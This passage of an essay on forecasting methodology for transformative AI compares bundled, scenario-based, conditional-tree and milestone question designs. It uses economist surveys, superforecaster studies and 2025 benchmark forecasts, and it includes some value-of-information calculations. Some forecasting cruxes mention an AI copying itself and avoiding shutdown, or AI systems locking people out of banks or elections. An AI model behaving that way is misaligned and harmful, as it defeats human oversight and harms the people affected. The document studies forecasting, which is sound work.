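|---|---|---|
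| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% |

Unlike the imaginary pair, the real economists disagreed mainly about growth within a scenario, which accounted for 98% of their disagreement. Disagreement made up 16.4% of the total variance. The difference between scenarios accounted for only about 5% of the variance, and nearly all of that was individual uncertainty rather than disagreement. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it will arrive.

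### Disagreement hidden inside a scenario

That conclusion assumes that everyone who forecast growth under "rapid progress" imagined the same world. Suppose two economists agree that growth would be 3% if AI did only office work and 5% if capable robots worked too. One imagines clumsy robots in the rapid scenario and answers 3%, while the other imagines capable ones and answers 5%. In the decomposition, this would appear as a disagreement about economics, although their answers differ only because they assumed different robots.

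Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its effect was small. Respondents whose written explanations departed from the scenario descriptions mostly assumed the same thing, that progress would be faster in thinking tasks and slower in robotics. This is somewhat reassuring, but people seldom write down everything they assume, and one respondent may picture AI that barely meets the "rapid" description while another pictures AI far beyond it.

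Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI, because a quarter of economists gave the slow scenario 17% or less and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This probably matters little for growth in 2030. Using the economists' median figures, moving between these views changes expected growth by only about 0.3 percentage points. Even if half the economists held each view, the difference would explain less than 1% of the total variance.

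The results for 2050 are harder to interpret. The scenarios describe AI only in 2030, so two economists who both assume slow progress until then may expect very different AI in 2045. For the share of adults in the labour force, disagreement within scenarios rises from 11.6% of the variance in 2030 to 39.7% in 2050. Some of that increase could easily be disagreement about how AI will develop in the 2030s and 2040s, which the method counts as disagreement about economics.

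The 0.3% is small partly because economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so it also doesn't mean that they agree about AI. If one economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, their overall growth forecasts differ by about 0.13 points. In a group that expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same disagreement about AI would make growth forecasts differ far more. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations.

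### Conditional trees

Organisers can ask people which events would change their minds, instead of writing the scenarios before asking for forecasts, as Karger and colleagues did. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then suggested an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a nearer date, usually 2030, and would raise their estimate a lot. Assuming that it had happened, they suggested another for about 2050 and a third for about 2070. Each interview produced a branch of a tree, with a new probability of extinction at every step.

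The team turned these suggestions into 75 forecasting questions and measured how useful each would be by its value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of something else. The calculation starts from the uncertainty in a probability p, which statisticians call entropy:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Entropy is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. If U is the event that matters in the end and C is the event in the nearer question, the value of information is the uncertainty about U now, minus the uncertainty the forecaster expects to have left after learning whether C happened:

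H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U given C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U given not C)).

McCaslin and colleagues write the formula using the distance between the old and new probabilities, which gives the same result for consistent forecasts. They then divide by H(P(U)) to get the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove.

Ana and Ben, who both gave 10% to the growth question, show what this measure adds. Let U be the whole question resolving yes, and C the desk-job AI arriving before 2036. If C doesn't happen, U is impossible. If it does, Ben's probability of U rises to 40% and Ana's to 12.5%.

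Ben: 0.325 − 0.25 × 0.673 = 0.157, or 48% of 0.325

Ana: 0.325 − 0.80 × 0.377 = 0.024, or 7% of 0.325

Learning whether the AI had arrived would remove almost half of Ben's uncertainty but very little of Ana's, because she already expects it to arrive. Evidence about how the economy absorbs new technology would be more likely to change her mind.

### The ninefold advantage

Eight superforecasters who thought extinction from AI very unlikely rated the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each of a smaller set. They also rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews removed nine times as much uncertainty on average as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

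The ninefold advantage depends substantially on one forecaster's answer to one question. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would lock large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or other parts of ordinary life. On average it removed 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, but most of this came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That removes 25% of their uncertainty. Without this answer, the question's average falls to about 0.5% and the ninefold advantage falls to roughly sixfold.

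The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because the same eight people had helped to choose which ones reached the longer survey, whereas McCaslin and colleagues chose the platform questions for their popularity. Most people who forecast popular questions, such as whether an AI will make a film, aren't trying to learn about extinction. The study shows that such questions can be nearly useless for that purpose, and that asking experts what would change their minds is a promising way to find better ones. Nobody can check whether the better questions lead to more accurate forecasts until at least some of them resolve.

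Some of the highest-rated questions were bundles. The one with the highest average, 6.3%, requires that AI systems kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and that a panel of experts then find that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk. Ten of the 25 questions about alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) combined different themes, and eight of those ten joined them with "and".

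Two separate answers are never less informative than one combined answer, because anyone who knows the answers to both parts also knows the answer to the combination. McCaslin and colleagues defend combined questions on the grounds that adding independent information usually makes a good question slightly better, which is reasonable if the organiser can ask only one question. But a "no" to the question about a million deaths could mean that no disaster happened, or that one happened and governments responded well, and someone worried about extinction would want to know which.

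The question "No aligned AGI" shows how a bundle can mislead. It resolves yes if, by 2070, no AI system both performs well on tests of general ability and appears to be aligned. The experts considered it their most informative question, and on average a yes would have raised their estimates of the risk. The superforecasters would have lowered theirs, apparently because they thought a yes more likely to mean that no AGI existed at all. Asking separately whether AGI exists and whether any AGI is aligned would remove the ambiguity.

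### Looking for the source of a disagreement

A question can be informative to two people without bringing their forecasts closer together. Ana and Ben agree on 10% now, but they would be 27.5 percentage points apart if the desk-job AI arrived. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk therefore also measured how much each question could be expected to narrow the gap between the two sides.

Participants proposed and discussed "cruxes", short-term events that would change their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

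The sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of harm, while the concerned participants cared more about whether alignment research was succeeding, so evidence that would persuade one side would often not persuade the other. The institute also notes that large disagreements rarely depend on a single near-term question. If both sides expected the answer to bring their views together, their views would already be closer.

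In a 2025 pilot with the same institute, METR split one path to transformative AI into two steps. It asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029, and how likely various extreme social changes were. It measured progress by "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were additional computing power. Participants made these forecasts first without assumptions, then assuming that AI had reached particular milestones.

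| Median chance of a threefold speed-up | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

When participants assumed that AI could do month-long research projects, the superforecasters' estimates moved towards the experts', closing most of the gap. This suggests that the two groups had disagreed more about whether AI would reach that level than about how reaching it would affect AI research. With 18 participants, though, one or two unusual answers could have produced the pattern.

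In the second step, however, the superforecasters gave each of four extreme events a probability of less than 0.5%, while the experts gave each more than 18%. The events included a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of world energy use within a year. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold speed-up raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap.

The apparent disagreement about how AI affects society may have arisen because the groups were imagining different conditions. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI would exist, while the superforecasters were divided about this. As with the rapid scenario in the economists' survey, different interpretations of the condition may have hidden a disagreement about AI. METR could test this by asking how likely AGI would be after such a speed-up, and then how likely the extreme events would be if AGI existed.

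### Separate questions about beliefs and votes

LEAP's scenario question combined forecasters' beliefs about AI with their expectations of how a panel would vote. titotal suggested replacing it with three questions.

- **A.** How likely is slow, moderate or rapid progress?
- **B.** How likely is each scenario to be the panel's most common choice?
- **C.** If progress is rapid in your own estimation, what share of the panel will say so? (The organiser repeats this for the other scenarios.)

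A gives the figure most readers want, but nobody can score it objectively. The organiser can score B once the panel has voted. To score C, the organiser must first ask each forecaster which scenario they think came true. Forecasters could choose the scenario that makes their forecast look best, so organisers should rely mainly on B to identify accurate forecasters.

titotal would drop B or C, but not A, if three questions were too many. There is still a case for asking about votes, beyond the need for scoring. As a commenter on titotal's post points out, researchers sometimes ask what other people will say because respondents may be reluctant to admit their own views.

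### Testing wording at random

Organisers can test whether bundling distorts answers by randomly assigning forecasters to different versions of a question. For the growth question, one group would give a single probability for the whole scenario. A second would give separate probabilities that the AI arrives, that researchers built it in the specified way and that the growth follows, and the organiser would multiply each person's answers. A third would answer the parts first and then the whole, which would show whether thinking about the parts changes the overall answer.

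If the first group's average were well above the second's, people would probably be overestimating the combined story. But the second group's answers could also be too low, because people who avoid probabilities near 100% underestimate chains of likely steps. The experiment would therefore measure how much the wording affects forecasts, but not which version is more accurate. Short-term questions with the same structure could help settle that, because organisers could score both versions within months.

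No one seems to have published such an experiment on forecasts of transformative AI. One obstacle is the number of people required. If answers varied as much as AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk did, with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, the experiment would need about 330 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and LEAP had only 339 experts in total. The public could take part instead, but experts might react differently to the same wording.

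### Single milestones that can be scored

Organisers can avoid conditions by asking about individual events in the near future. In the 2025 AI forecasting survey, 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, forecast benchmark scores and some effects of AI for the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Level when forecasting began | Median forecast | Result |
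|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
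| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks but much worse on the effects of AI. They expected about half the revenue the companies reached and about three times as much public concern. A single question about "AI progress and its impact in 2025" would have hidden this difference.

Some of the revenue error came from the question itself. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, was below the true total of about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

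The survey also included four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. OpenAI raised the other three ratings, for which the median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. On the Metaculus scale, these forecasts would have averaged about −3, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

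These scores are weak evidence of who is right in the long run. People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Two people may also agree about next year's benchmarks but disagree about how much benchmarks matter. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ mainly for this reason. To learn which of them is right, organisers need milestones closer to what they disagree about, such as how much paid work companies hand over to AI.

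### Limits of conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast doesn't necessarily describe cause and effect. The economists expected growth of 3.3% with rapid AI progress and 2.0% with slow progress. Part of that gap may exist because peace and plentiful investment would help both AI and the rest of the economy, so a government that sped up AI with subsidies might not gain the full 1.3 percentage points. McCaslin and colleagues allowed non-causal links because an event can be a useful warning of danger without contributing to it.

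Organisers who want causal estimates have to ask for them explicitly. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the effect of each of six policies in isolation, ignoring the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. For example, economists thought that a large federal programme to accelerate AI would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030. Such estimates are harder to score than conditional forecasts because nobody can observe the same economy with and without the policy.

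Forecasts conditional on an unlikely event can also contradict a forecaster's other answers. If a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and a warning event a 20% chance, the probability of extinction after the warning can't exceed 5%, because 20% × 5% = 1%. The superforecasters in the conditional trees study often broke this rule at first, and the survey software prompted them to revise their answers. Fixing the inconsistency doesn't establish which of the original numbers was wrong.

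Many conditional forecasts also never get scored. The economists' average implies an 86% chance that the rapid scenario won't be the best match for 2030, in which case nobody can check the forecasts that assumed it. A forecaster who knows this has little financial reason to think carefully about the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues offered prizes for good written explanations, which reward effort but not accuracy.

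Asking about combinations of events may change forecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues later asked seven of their superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four warning events. The group's average probability of extinction was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey. Two people had raised their figures about fourfold, one from 1% to 4.2%. At least seven months had passed, so news about AI may have changed their minds. But the detailed list may also have made extinction easier to imagine, as unpacking often does.

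More questions also mean more work. Four yes-or-no events have 16 possible combinations, and ten have 1,024. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take the economists' survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, and 147 finished it. People willing to spend a working day on forecasts of AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The experts in the conditional trees study were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions, so each rated only three or six.

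### Choosing a design

| Design | What it separates | Scoring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bundled question | Nothing | One score for the whole | Opposite views can produce the same answer |
| A chain of stages | Each step towards one outcome | Each step, if the earlier ones happen | Misses other routes to the outcome |
| Scenarios, then outcomes under each | The pace of AI from its effects | Only the scenario that happens | People picture the same scenario differently |
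| Conditional tree | Events that would change a forecaster's mind | The early events, then one branch | Slow, expensive and prone to bundling |
| Beliefs and votes asked separately | Views of AI from views of the panel | The votes only | The belief itself has no objective score |
| Randomly assigned wordings | The effect of the wording from opinion | Not needed to detect an effect | Needs hundreds of people |
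| Single near-term milestones | One measurable event from all others | Soon, for everyone | May reveal little about the long run |
| The effect of one intervention | Cause from correlation | Rarely possible | Depends on an alternative world nobody can observe |

For the growth question, single milestones work well for the AI's arrival, and conditional questions are useful for what follows. The original wording asked forecasters to judge together whether the desk-job AI would arrive before 2036, whether it would come from automated research and whether world growth would exceed 10%. An organiser could replace it with four questions.

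| Part | New question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When will an evaluator named in advance report that one AI system did at least 95% of 200 unpublished office projects as well as the median professional, for no more than that professional's pay? | Probability by the end of 2028, 2031 and 2035 |
| Mechanism | If this happens before 2036, will an auditor find that AI systems chose and ran most of the experiments used to develop the system, measured by computing time? | One probability |
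| Outcome | Will the World Bank's first estimate of world economic growth exceed 10% for any year before 2036? | Separate probabilities if the AI arrives through mostly automated research, if it arrives another way, and if it doesn't arrive |
| Cause | If the AI arrives, how much lower would growth be in the following year if no company could use it? | Percentage points, unscored |

Some problems remain. Success on 95% of a sample of projects is easier than doing "any desk job", so forecasters should give it a somewhat higher probability. The evaluator may close or a developer may refuse an audit, so the rules need to name replacements and state when the organiser will annul a question. An AI that arrives in late 2035 would have almost no time to affect growth before the deadline. To distinguish a late arrival from a slow economic response, the organiser could add a question about growth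 in the five years after the AI arrives.

Suppose Ana and Ben give these parts the same probabilities they gave the original ones. Suppose also that an AI meets the standard in 2031, an auditor finds that AI systems did most of the research, and growth never passes 10%.

| Score on the Metaculus scale | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The AI arrives before 2036 | +68 | −100 |
| AI systems did most of the research | 0 | 0 |
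| Growth stays at or below 10% | +58 | −132 |
| The original bundled question | +85 | +85 |
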